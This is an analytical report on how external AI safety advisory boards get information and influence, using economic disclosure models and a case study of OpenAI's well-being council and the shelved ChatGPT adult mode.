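# External Advisory Boards for AI Safety: Information Rights, Influence and Resignation

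## What is an external advisory board, and what are information rights?

An external advisory board is a standing group of people from outside a company who advise it but whose advice is not binding. Companies also call these groups councils or panels, and this report uses the terms interchangeably. Firms that build artificial intelligence (AI) have set up several since at least 2019. Members have included academics, clinicians and former officials, and they have been asked for advice on subjects including police equipment and how a chatbot should respond to a teenager in distress.

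External advisers do not work in the company's offices or read its internal messages, so they mostly learn of a new product when somebody at the company decides to tell them. Information rights reduce this dependence. They are entitlements, enforceable or at least published, to receive information, to ask for more, and to say publicly what the advisers learned or what the company refused to provide. Independence is the degree to which a company cannot reward, remove, silence or dissolve its advisers for what they say. It does not guarantee access to information, and a company can brief its advisers well while keeping the power to dismiss them.

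OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced a typical external advisory board. OpenAI asked a group of researchers and clinicians to "advise us, pose questions" and help define healthy interactions with AI. It said it remained responsible for its own decisions. It promised regular check-ins and recurring meetings, but mentioned no right for the council to see documents, hear about launches in advance or publish.

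### How it differs from other bodies

An advisory board can be distinguished from the bodies around it by who appoints it, what it can compel, and whom it reports to. The company's management usually appoints the board and receives its reports, and the board usually has no power to compel anything.

The board of directors legally governs the company. Shareholders normally elect it, but at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint a majority of the directors, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). Directors set priorities, oversee risk and can dismiss the chief executive, and they report to nobody else inside the company. These powers do not ensure that directors are well informed. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) notes that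 many directors work part-time and rely on the information management gives them.

An internal safety committee consists of employees. Management appoints them, gives them their authority and receives their reports. Microsoft's AETHER Committee, which advises the company's leadership on AI, is an example. A committee of the board of directors instead draws its authority from the directors. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example, belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

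An auditor checks an organisation's claims, whereas an adviser recommends what it should do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities and records to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. The company commonly hires the auditor, and their contract sets what the auditor may see. The paper proposes that the full report go to directors and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version.

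Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work temporarily inside an AI company to test specified safety claims. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that would do this. Embedded evaluators have little more power to compel the company than an advisory board does, but they handle the evidence themselves and report to the public as well as to the company.

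Meta's Oversight Board is not an advisory board in the strict sense, because it makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, though people often discuss it as one. A body can also pass all three tests while having nothing to do with safety oversight. For example, Anthropic (2025) announced a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council whose job was to help find high-impact government uses for the company's systems.

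### The six parts of information rights

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides outside testers' access into access to the model, information about the model, and time. It does so partly because the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. Advisers mostly weigh decisions and do not test models, so their rights need a different division, into six parts: notice, scope of documents, the right to ask, access to staff, the means to verify and the right to publish.

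Imagine a company that plans to launch a talking companion model on 1 June and has an advisory board of eight.

Notice means that the board hears of a decision early enough to affect it. In the imagined launch, the members hear of the plan on 1 April, while the engineers can still change the product, rather than on 30 May. Even professional testers often have little time. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. To give reviewers longer, the company must assign staff to them and may have to move its release date.

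The scope of documents determines which records the board may read. The members receive the whole test report on the companion model, including the conversations in which it encouraged a distressed user, rather than slides about it. For auditors, Brundage and colleagues want a scope that can extend to model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records. An advisory board could do without most of that, but it needs decision-relevant information, meaning facts that could change which option an informed adviser would recommend, such as test results, incident reports and launch plans.

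Information rights include a separate right to ask, because no list drawn up in advance will cover everything. If a member notices that the testers worked only in English, for example, the member can ask for results in Spanish and must get either the results or a written refusal. The refusal matters nearly as much as the results would. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for further access, but Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions.

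Access to staff lets advisers learn things that nobody wrote down. For example, a member can call the engineer who ran the tests, without a manager on the line, and ask what worried her. Companies tend to restrict this access tightly. If an OpenAI employee whom the company has not approved beforehand approaches Apollo Research's evaluators, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI said, however, that assessors may ask to speak to others.

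A board with the means to verify the company's claims doesn't have to take its word for them. For example, the members could pay a contractor to rerun a hundred of the test conversations on the exact version that will go on sale. Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true. Attestation, a company's formal confirmation of a fact that an evaluator learned informally, is weaker. It puts the company on record, which is useful if the fact later proves false, but the company is still the only source for it.

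The last right is the right to publish. On 2 June the board discloses in a two-page note that it advised a delay and that the company withheld the Spanish results. This right usually comes with redaction, the removal of confidential material before publication. A narrower version can apply when the findings themselves must stay secret. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an agreement that gives Apollo's researchers what they call "meta-transparency" rights, which let them publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. Advisers with such rights could at least tell outsiders what the company did not show the board.

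Companies have legitimate reasons to limit information rights. Charnock and colleagues list leaks of trade secrets, exposure of weaknesses that attackers could exploit, and the staff time needed to support external evaluators. They think three safeguards from other industries can probably contain these risks: on-site reading rooms, temporary accounts and non-disclosure agreements. Their argument concerns professional evaluators, and a part-time adviser with a university laptop may be harder to secure. But that objection applies mainly to sharing technical documents, and much less to notifying a board or answering its questions in writing.

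### The parts of independence

Informed advisers may still keep quiet. How freely they can speak depends on how they are appointed, removed and paid, how long they serve, what they must keep confidential, and who can dissolve the board.

Schuett and colleagues write that either the company's directors or a special formation committee can choose an advisory board's first members. At Axon, which makes police equipment, the directors chose the first members of the ethics board. Schuett and colleagues argue that an advisory board is more independent if it then selects its own new members, because a company that keeps this power can change the board's direction over time. They would allow a member to be removed only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, and never for the substance of the member's decisions.

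Pay is harder to arrange. Unpaid service suits only boards with light duties, but direct payment gives the company leverage over members. Axon paid its members $5,000 a year and $5,000 for each meeting they attended, and covered their travel. Schuett and colleagues prefer indirect payment, such as through a trust that the company funds several years ahead. Terms of office raise a similar problem. A fixed term protects an adviser from sudden dismissal, but if the company decides on renewal, an adviser who wants to stay has a reason to be agreeable as the date approaches.

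Confidentiality duties can be legitimate, but their scope matters. A duty that covers all dealings with the company stops an adviser from saying that she disagreed with a launch, which a duty to protect a trade secret would still allow. The power to dissolve a board limits every other protection, because rules on terms and removal don't help members once the board no longer exists. Google shut down its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council one week after announcing it.

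Brundage and colleagues also propose safeguards for auditors that would work for advisers with little change. They call for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable reviewer, and cooling-off periods for people moving between industry and audit roles.

### Five design choices

Schuett and colleagues treat these questions as part of a larger set about which "ethics board" designs would reduce large-scale harm from AI. They define an ethics board as a collective body whose purpose is to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour. The researchers reason from corporate practice and a handful of cases, do not measure whether any design works, and doubt that one design could suit every company. They organise the options, as they stood in 2023, under five choices.

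A company must decide what the board is for. The board could advise the directors, oversee model releases and research publications, support risk assessments, review risk management in general, interpret the company's ethical principles, or receive reports from whistleblowers. Its purpose largely determines which information rights matter. For example, a board that reviews releases needs notice of them, and one that hears whistleblowers needs staff to be able to reach it. Schuett and colleagues warn that if the board supports risk assessments, other teams may work less thoroughly because they count on it to catch their mistakes.

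The paper's central trade-off lies in the choice of legal structure. The paper defines an external board as a separate legal entity that has a contract with the company, and an internal board as a part of the company whose members are employees. An external board is more independent, is a more credible commitment, and can bind the company through the contract, but it may take longer to get information and to understand how the company works. Internal members know the culture and have colleagues to ask, but they face repercussions if they recommend something unwelcome, and senior management can disband their board at will.

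Many advisory councils match neither description. OpenAI's well-being council, for example, is made up of outsiders, but OpenAI announced no separate legal entity for it. Such a council may have the disadvantages of both forms: its members see as little of the company as other outsiders do, and the company can close it down as it could an internal body. Written information rights are one way to address the first problem.

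Most of the boards that Schuett and colleagues examined had between 10 and 20 members, and none of the external ones seemed to require full-time work. Axon's had two official meetings a year, with contact in between as needed. That is little time to follow a company that releases models continually. Schuett and colleagues expect senior people to find it easier to get information and influence key decisions, which matters most on boards that can only advise.

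A board's decision-making rules can prevent it from acting. If the quorum or the required majority is too high, the board tends not to act, and if it can meet only at the company's request, it cannot respond to an emergency. A contract can make an external board's decisions binding, but the company may still break the contract and accept liability. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues could name only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's. The others had to rely on publishing their advice, threatening to resign, or hoping that employees and shareholders would take their side.

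The last of the five choices Schuett and colleagues consider is resources, which include money, outside expertise and information. They write that internal boards have some information by default, while external boards must rely on public sources and what the company decides to share. Both can seek more by formally requesting documents or having an informal coffee with employees. Information from the company is convenient but may be biased. Managers may withhold facts, misrepresent them, deliver them late or bury them in long documents, sometimes unintentionally. Gathering evidence independently is slower, and some of it, such as the minutes of directors' meetings, may be unavailable to the board. Whistleblowers may be too negative. Schuett and colleagues expect internal auditors and external assurance providers to supply the most objective information, and they advise boards to combine several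 sources and cross-check anything important.

This is sensible advice for a board member, but although Schuett and colleagues mention document requests, they don't propose a duty for the company to answer them, a deadline for answering, or a consequence for refusing.

The AI companies' own bodies show how widely formal power varies.

| Body | Company | Years | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Technology External Advisory Council | Google | 2019 | Advice |
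| AI and Policing Technologies Ethics Board | Axon | Until 2022 | Advice |
| Oversight Board | Meta | Active by 2023 | Binding decisions on content |
| Expert Council on Well-Being and AI | OpenAI | From 2025 | Advice |
| Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI Foundation | Active in 2026 | Oversight on behalf of the Foundation's board |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Anthropic | Active in 2026 | Appointment of a majority of directors; advice |
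| Embedded assessors | OpenAI | From 2026 | Testing and publication within agreed limits |

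## Can advisers influence a decision without seeing the evidence?

An advisory board's influence depends on whether managers find its advice worth following. Economists have studied a similar problem inside firms, where the person with the right to decide often knows less than her subordinates. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority", and argue that real authority depends on who has the information.

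In their model, a boss and a subordinate choose among several projects that look identical until somebody investigates them. Each person investigates and learns either everything about the projects or nothing. If the boss learns the facts, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate learns them, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it, because some of the others would be much worse and she can't tell which. Suppose she learns the facts 20% of the time and he learns them 90% of the time. His recommendation then determines the choice in 72% of cases (0.8 × 0.9), although she could overrule him in every one.

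Aghion and Tirole find that a boss approves more proposals unchecked when she oversees too many activities or when a decision is urgent. They mention that outside members of a thesis jury usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once it is finished. An advisory board that hears of a launch two days beforehand is in much the same position.

An external advisory board is in a weaker position than the uninformed boss, because it lacks both the information and the right to decide. According to the theory, it can still have influence if its members know more about a product's risks than the executive who must approve the launch, and if she believes they want roughly what she wants. She then has good reason to follow their advice, just as the boss follows her subordinate's. But the company's own staff are usually the ones with that knowledge.

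Aghion and Tirole also describe how an uninformed boss can use her formal power. If her subordinate has evidence that she can check, she can refuse to approve any proposal until he shows that it is not harmful. An advisory board has no approval to withhold, but it can refuse to endorse a launch until it sees the test results. Aghion and Tirole's analysis is a mathematical model, and they acknowledge that real authority is hard to measure in practice.

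### A release decision with and without the test result

An invented example shows how much one test result can be worth. A company must decide whether to release a model that has a 10% chance of causing serious harm, which would mean a loss of 5 units. Delaying the release prevents the harm but means a loss of 1 unit. The company has a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones.

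Delay brings a certain loss of 1, so it is worthwhile only if the expected harm from release is greater than 1, which requires a probability of harm above 20%. Without the test result, the expected harm is 0.5 (10% of 5), so the best advice is to release.

If 100 of 1,000 such models are dangerous, the test flags 80 of them and 90 of the 900 safe ones. Of the 170 flagged models, 80 (47%) are dangerous, compared with 10% of all the models. Of the 830 that pass, 20 (2.4%) are dangerous.

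| What the adviser knows | Chance of harm | Expected cost of release | Cost of delay | Best advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test result | 10% | 0.50 | 1 | Release |
| The test raised an alarm | 47% | 2.35 | 1 | Delay |
| The test raised no alarm | 2.4% | 0.12 | 1 | Release |

An informed adviser recommends 170 delays and misses 20 dangerous models. The delays cause a loss of 170 units and the missed models a loss of 100. The average loss is 0.27 units per model, compared with 0.50 for an adviser who never sees a result.

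The uninformed adviser gives the best advice she can without the evidence, but it is the same every time, so the company could write it down before the meeting. If she always recommended delay to be safe, the average loss would rise to 1.

The result matters even more if the company does not bear all of the harm. Suppose it would bear only 2 of the 5 units and its users would bear the rest. After an alarm, the company's own expected loss from releasing the model is 0.94, slightly less than the loss from delay, so it prefers to release. An adviser who had seen the alarm would object, but one who had not would agree with the company and recommend releasing a model that has almost an even chance of causing harm.

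### When silence counts as bad news

A board that does not receive a result can still learn something from its absence. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a salesman who can hide facts about his product but cannot misstate them. The buyer knows this and assumes that whatever the salesman hides is unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything relevant.

Suppose a safety test gives scores from 1 to 10, with 10 the safest. A company with a 10 will show it, so a board that sees no score can conclude that the score is 9 or lower. A company with a 9 will then also want to show its score, to avoid being mistaken for one with a 4. The same logic applies to an 8, and so on down, until only a company with a 1 gains nothing by disclosing. In the release example, a board that knows the company has a result but doesn't receive it should assume that the result was alarming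 and recommend delay.

This conclusion depends on strong conditions. Disclosing information must not itself harm the salesman, and the buyer must be able to detect that he is hiding something. Milgrom points out that the buyer must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." An outside board can rarely verify this. Disclosure can also harm an AI company, which may withhold a good result because it would reveal a trade secret.

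Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the facts. The salesman presents the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst he has seen. This rule is useful for a board that meets twice a year. If a company ran 40 tests and presents 5, the members should assume that the other 35 results are no better than the weakest of the 5, rather than treat the 5 as typical.

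Silence is harder to interpret when the company may have nothing to disclose. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why managers withhold news that would move a company's share price without changing its future earnings. In the better-known one, investors cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news, so the share price falls less than it would if they knew he was hiding something.

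The same uncertainty protects a company when the board doesn't know whether it ran a safety test. Suppose the board in the release example thinks there is a 50% chance that the company ran the test, and expects the company to disclose a clean result but hide an alarm. Silence then raises the board's estimate of the chance of harm from 10% to about 15%, still below the 20% that would justify delay. The board would have to be about 68% sure that the company had run the test before silence alone justified recommending delay.

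A list of the tests a company has run would therefore help its advisers, even without the results. But it would also give a company eager to launch a reason not to test at all. If the board knows that no test took place, its estimate goes back to 10% and its best advice is to release. The list works properly only if the company has also committed to running particular tests.

### When advisers cannot check what they hear

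Milgrom's salesman cannot lie, but advisers often hear claims they cannot check, such as a manager's assurance that the safety team is comfortable with a launch. Economists call a claim "cheap talk" when the listener cannot verify it and making it does not in itself help or hurt the speaker. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when the speaker and the listener want different things, the speaker divides the possible facts into ranges and in effect reports only which range the truth falls in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the proof that such an outcome exists, and the theorem stands.

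For example, suppose a company privately knows how serious a flaw is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. The board would recommend one day of delay for each point. The company also wants to fix the flaw, but it prefers a delay 10 days shorter than the board does, and dislikes a day too many as much as a day too few. If the board believed exact scores, the company would subtract 10 from each. The board would learn to add 10 back, the company would subtract more, and eventually the board could learn nothing from the scores.

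The company can still credibly tell the board whether its score is below or above 70. The board responds to "below 70" with a delay of 35 days and to "above 70" with 85, the midpoints of the two ranges. A company with a score of exactly 70 wants 60 days, which is equally far from both. A company with a lower score prefers the 35-day delay, and one with a higher score prefers the 85-day delay, so neither has a reason to lie about its range. The reassuring message is less precise because it covers both trivial and fairly serious flaws.

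If the company and the board disagreed by 5 days, the company could credibly use three ranges, divided at about 53 and 87. If they disagreed by 25 days or more, nothing it said would be informative. Sobel and Crawford show more generally that communication can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer. Advisers who share the company's aims can therefore learn a fair amount from talking to it, while those who expect to disagree with it need documents and test records more.

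### Why managers may tell a stricter board less

Independence makes advisers more willing to object, but it can also reduce how much information they receive. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) examines boards of directors that both advise the chief executive and monitor him. If he shares information, he gets better advice, but the directors can also interfere more effectively with his plans, and an independent board is more likely to do so.

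In the working-paper version, Adams and Ferreira (2005) show that, in their model, the chief executive tells the board what he knows until its independence passes a threshold, after which he tells it nothing. The threshold is lower if he strongly dislikes losing control. Shareholders may then do better with a friendlier board that hears more, though in some cases they still prefer a fully independent board without his information.

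Directors might try punishing a chief executive who withholds information. Adams and Ferreira doubt that this would work, because directors with little time may not know what to ask for. And if the chief executive often has nothing to report, punishing silence would often be unfair. Like Dye's investors, the board cannot tell whether someone who stays silent is hiding news or has none.

This theory may not apply to external advisers, because they cannot take a decision away from management. It could even imply that managers should be more open with them than with directors. Adams and Ferreira compare the single board used in the United States with the two-tier system of some European countries, in which separate bodies can advise and monitor. In their model, a manager has no reason to hide information from a body that only advises him.

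An advisory board that can publish its disagreements, brief the directors or resign in protest can weaken managers' control, so managers who brief it voluntarily have a reason to tell it less. Aghion and Tirole reach a similar result with a different argument: a subordinate whose aims differ sharply from his boss's is less willing to share information if she can overrule him. Making a board more independent without giving it a right to information may therefore leave it less well informed. A written duty to disclose particular records would reduce the problem.

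Adams (2009), in *Asking Directors About Their Dual Roles*, surveyed the directors and chief executives of publicly traded companies in Sweden, and 502 directors replied, a response rate of about 37%. Directors who reported that the chief executive often asked for their advice felt better informed. Those who described their role mainly as monitoring felt they took less part in discussions. This fits the theory, but it does not show that being asked for advice makes directors better informed, because chief executives may consult the directors they already keep informed.

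On a scale from 1 to 6, the surveyed directors' average agreement that management gave them sufficient information was 4.8. This is evidence against the view that managers routinely withhold information from boards, although a director who has never heard of a failed test cannot complain about not being told. The respondents also sat on governing boards with legal powers, so outside advisers' experience may differ.

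### The case for advice without confidential information

Adams and Ferreira assume that a board can learn nothing useful about a decision unless it knows which options are relevant. Advice from an uninformed board is therefore worthless in their model. This assumption is much too pessimistic for many safety questions, because advisers bring knowledge that the company does not have.

Suppose the model in the release example is a companion chatbot for teenagers. A psychiatrist who has treated suicidal patients may recognise that the planned responses would discourage a teenager from seeking help. If she convinces the company that the chance of harm is 30% rather than 10%, the expected loss from release rises from 0.5 to 1.5, and delay becomes the better choice. She would then have changed the decision without seeing any confidential test results. OpenAI's well-being council could in principle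 do the same.

Advisers can also change a decision by questioning the company's values. The figure of 5 for harm includes a judgement about whose suffering counts and how much. Laboratory tests can't settle that judgement, and engineers have no special authority on it. Suppose advisers persuade the company that it has ignored the effects on users' families and that the true figure is 15. The expected harm from releasing without a test is then 1.5, so the company should delay.

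Some of an adviser's most useful contributions may be questions. Staff who have worked on a product for a year share assumptions they no longer notice, and an outsider can ask, for example, why nobody tested it with younger users. If the company in the release example had not planned to run its test, an adviser who suggested it would reduce the expected cost from 0.50 to 0.27. She would not need to see the result, as long as the company acted on it.

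Outside advisers can also give a decision public legitimacy. Parents may reasonably have more confidence in rules for teenage users if child psychologists helped write them, and a company that wants this confidence has a reason to listen to the psychologists. Advisers can honestly provide this legitimacy without seeing confidential data, as long as the public understands what they did. If people assume the psychologists also checked whether the chatbot follows the rules, the psychologists' involvement will reassure them too much.

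Access to confidential documents also has disadvantages. Advisers who read them may be able to say less in public afterwards, and may put too much trust in favourable results the company has chosen to show them. A critic who relies on published research and her own experience avoids both problems.

These are good reasons to consult outsiders even when they can see very little. But their advice helps most when the company wants the same outcome as they do and has merely overlooked something. Suggesting a test to the company that would bear only 2 of the 5 units of harm achieves nothing, because it prefers to release the model whatever the test finds. Advisers also need notice of what the company is planning, since the psychiatrist cannot warn against a chatbot she doesn't know exists.

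### Which decisions depend on the evidence

For some safety decisions, no plausible test result would change the advice. In the release example, if the harm would be less than about 2.1 units, release is the better choice even after an alarm. If it would be more than about 41.5 units, delay is better even after a clean result, because the test misses too many dangerous models. Between those values, the best advice depends on the result. Advisers can therefore reasonably oppose a product without seeing the data if they believe that the possible harm is catastrophic and the available tests are too weak to rule it out. They do need to know how reliable the tests are, but that information may be public.

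Advisers' domain knowledge and values matter most when a company is setting general rules or deciding what to build. Clinicians can advise on how a chatbot should respond to a user who mentions self-harm, and civil-rights experts can advise on whether a company should sell a type of surveillance equipment to police. Neither group needs unreleased test results to give important advice, though incident reports would make it more specific.

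The argument that influence needs information is strongest for decisions about a particular system at a particular time, such as whether a model is safe enough to release this month, whether its safeguards work, or whether the company should withdraw it after an incident. General expertise cannot replace evidence about the system. A biologist may know which steps in making a pathogen are difficult, but only testing can show whether a given model helps people perform them.

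Many decisions involve both kinds of question, and advisers can sometimes separate them by agreeing on a rule in advance. In the release example, they could recommend before the test that the company delay if there is an alarm and release otherwise. To do this, they must judge the costs but don't need the confidential result. If the company follows the rule, the expected cost is 0.27, as low as if the advisers had seen everything. But a company that bears only part of the harm would want to break the rule after every alarm, and its advisers could not tell that it had done so without seeing the result.

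## Did OpenAI follow the advice of its well-being council?

In January 2026, OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI unanimously opposed a plan to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. By the end of March, OpenAI had shelved the plan. The timing suggests that the advice influenced the decision, but investors, employees and engineers had also given the company reasons to stop.

### How the dispute unfolded

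OpenAI first banned erotic content in late 2021, after AI Dungeon, a text game built on its technology, steered some players into scenes of violent sexual exploitation they had not requested. In 2024, before the council existed, a group of employees and executives proposed several products related to pornography. Colleagues replied that OpenAI was already struggling to keep its core services safe, especially for users' mental health, and the proposals did not go ahead. This account comes from *OpenAI's Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in the Hindustan Times. The report relies heavily on unnamed sources and internal documents.

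OpenAI began convening the council in 2025. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, published on 2 September, said that the council would advise on the company's "product, research, and policy decisions", which is broad enough to include erotica. On 14 October OpenAI formally introduced the council, which then had eight members. They had met once, to get to know the teams they would advise, according to *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*.

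Hours after the council was introduced, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December. His post surprised his own staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. When people criticised the plan, he replied that OpenAI was not the world's "moral police". Altman had therefore already promised and defended the feature in public when the council started work on it.

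The launch soon slipped to the first quarter of 2026. In December, Altman had sent staff a "code red" memo telling them to focus on improving the core ChatGPT experience, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Pushes Back 'Adult Mode' Rollout*. Council members meanwhile expressed strong reservations about the feature, and OpenAI told them it would go ahead anyway.

Council members were furious at a January meeting where company representatives were to update them on the plan. They warned that erotic chats could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors could find ways to access them. One member mentioned users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, and said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder describes a unanimous vote, but the Hindustan Times copy of the Journal's report says only that the members were unanimous.

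OpenAI continued to plan for a launch, but in early March it postponed adult mode without giving a new date. A spokesperson said that other work was a higher priority for more users and that "getting the experience right will take more time" (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*). The company said it still believed in treating adults like adults.

On 26 March, Sriram, writing for Reuters, cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. The company told the Financial Times it wanted to research the long-term effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments before making a product decision. The feature had no launch date as of 6 September, when Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests. So far, OpenAI has done what the council wanted, but it has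 not ruled out a later release.

### What the council knew when it objected

The council knew that OpenAI intended to proceed with the plan despite the members' reservations. Altman had also announced in his post that the company would rely on age checks. From their own research and public reports of users' deaths, the members could infer that erotic chats might deepen a lonely user's attachment to the chatbot and that some teenagers would get around an age check.

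It is much less clear whether they knew how badly the age check worked. OpenAI's age-prediction software at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults, according to the Journal's sources. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so at that rate the software would have let roughly 12 million of them into erotic chats. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives an error rate of about 10% of users, which may be a different measure because it could include adults mistaken for minors.

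The reports do not show that the council saw either figure before it objected. The Hindustan Times copy attributes the 12% to people familiar with the matter, does not date the measurement, and presents it separately from the January meeting. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* treats the 12% as evidence that the council's concerns were well founded, but it would support those concerns whether or not the members had seen it.

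Knowing the 12% figure would have strengthened the advisers' position. A company can agree that some minors will get past an age check and still launch. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that its age prediction performed about as well as others in the industry and would never be completely foolproof. With the figure, advisers could have asked for a more specific condition, such as no launch until independent tests put the rate below 1%. OpenAI would then have had to accept the condition, reject it or propose another.

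The council may have lacked other internal evidence. OpenAI employees had written documents warning of compulsive use, emotional overreliance, a drift towards more extreme material and less time for offline relationships. The Journal's reporters read these documents, but it is not known whether the council did. Engineers had also found that models trained on data with sexual content produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out, as The Next Web recounts from the Financial Times. Clinicians outside the company were unlikely to guess this without being told.

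OpenAI told the council about the launch in January, while there was still time to change or cancel it, but after the company had decided to go ahead. At the January meeting, members could protest and perhaps influence the safeguards, but they had less chance to help decide whether the product should exist.

### Why the advice on parental controls was easier to follow

OpenAI describes a much more cooperative relationship in its account of its parental controls. It consulted individual members before formally launching the council, and says they helped it decide which controls to build first and how to notify parents when a teenager seemed to be in acute distress. Their comments also shaped the tone of the messages, which OpenAI wanted to be caring and respectful to the whole family.

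The members were advising on parental controls that OpenAI already wanted to build. In September 2025 it had promised that parents would soon be able to link their accounts to their teenagers', turn off features such as chat history and receive alerts. The company did not have to give up a product, as it would have with adult mode, which Altman had suggested would increase growth and revenue. The members were also consulted while staff were still choosing between designs, so even modest suggestions could make a difference.

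Only OpenAI has reported this influence, and it claims only that the members affected priorities and wording. In 2026, Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that studies children's use of technology, tested ChatGPT's protections for teenagers, including the alerts to parents, with more than 4,000 prompts. It ran about half of them after OpenAI launched a new version for teenagers on 18 August. According to Clubic's *ChatGPT pour les ados*, conversations about suicidal thoughts, self-harm and eating disorders triggered no alerts on about a dozen newly linked accounts. Alerts worked only on accounts with several weeks of such conversations.

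OpenAI says these tests do not reflect how its protections work in practice. If the testers are right, some parents never received the messages that the advisers had helped make kinder.

### Would OpenAI have shelved adult mode anyway?

An adviser's influence is the difference between what a company did and what it would have done without the advice. Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done with adult mode without the council, but the order of events, the reasons it gave and the strength of the other pressures on it help to estimate this.

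The timing makes it less likely that the council's objection directly caused the delay. The members objected in January, so their objection cannot explain why OpenAI missed its December launch date, although their earlier reservations might have contributed. OpenAI kept the plan for about two months after the objection, and when it postponed the launch in March, it said it still wanted to release the feature. If the unanimous objection had persuaded executives, they would probably have dropped or changed the plan sooner.

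OpenAI's stated reasons are harder to interpret. Its wish to study emotional attachments closely matches one of the council's warnings, but its own staff had raised the same problem. Business Today (2026) attributes concerns about emotional dependence and access by minors to employees and investors, who may have taken these arguments from the council or reached the same conclusions independently. Companies also choose which reasons to publish, and citing a need for research looks better than admitting that investors dislike a product. OpenAI publicly credited council members with improving its parental controls, but it did not credit them in its reported statements about adult mode.

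Technical problems are the most convincing explanation for the March delay. OpenAI could not reliably keep minors out or prevent illegal content, which was a good reason to postpone the launch even if every adviser had supported the product. The Journal's sources said that internal concerns and technical challenges both contributed. Technical problems explain an indefinite suspension less well, because engineers might eventually have solved them.

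Investors had more power than the council to make OpenAI give up its plan for a sexual chatbot. Two people told the Financial Times that some investors questioned why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". The Next Web suggests this may have been the decisive objection. OpenAI also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and it had just listed them among the main risks in a financial document for investors. An investor could conclude from public information alone that the product was not worth the risk. Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* adds that investors had seen the trouble at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, after people used its chatbot Grok to create images that undressed people, including minors.

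OpenAI was also narrowing its range of products. In the same week that it shelved adult mode, it announced the closure of Sora, its video generator, which ended a planned $1 billion investment from Disney. It wanted to focus more on business tools and a "super app" built around ChatGPT. Since OpenAI was willing to give up the Disney deal, it might well have dropped a controversial chatbot feature even without advice from psychologists.

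Employees' opposition could also have been enough. They had helped to stop the 2024 proposals before the council existed, and this time some doubted that erotica fitted OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity. Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president in charge of product policy, also spoke out against adult mode. OpenAI fired her in early January, citing sex discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she calls "absolutely false". The company says her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised, according to Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'*.

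The best argument that the council influenced OpenAI is that its objections reached the press. While OpenAI was still preparing the launch, the Journal's report on Beiermeister mentioned that council members opposed it. The detailed account of the January meeting appeared in March, after the postponement but before the news that OpenAI had shelved the feature. Investors worried about the company's reputation could then read that experts it had chosen had warned of a "sexy suicide coach". This publicity fits the timing of the final decision much better than the private objection does.

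No source shows that news articles about the council's advice changed an investor's or executive's mind, and the Financial Times may have been describing a decision already under way. If publicity was decisive, the council's advice mattered because somebody told journalists about it. That is an unreliable substitute for a right to publish, since it depends on a leak and on a newspaper's interest.

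The members may also have influenced how OpenAI designed the feature. The company planned to allow only text, to monitor long-term effects and to train its models not to encourage exclusive relationships with users. These measures address some of the council's worries, but no report traces them to its advice.

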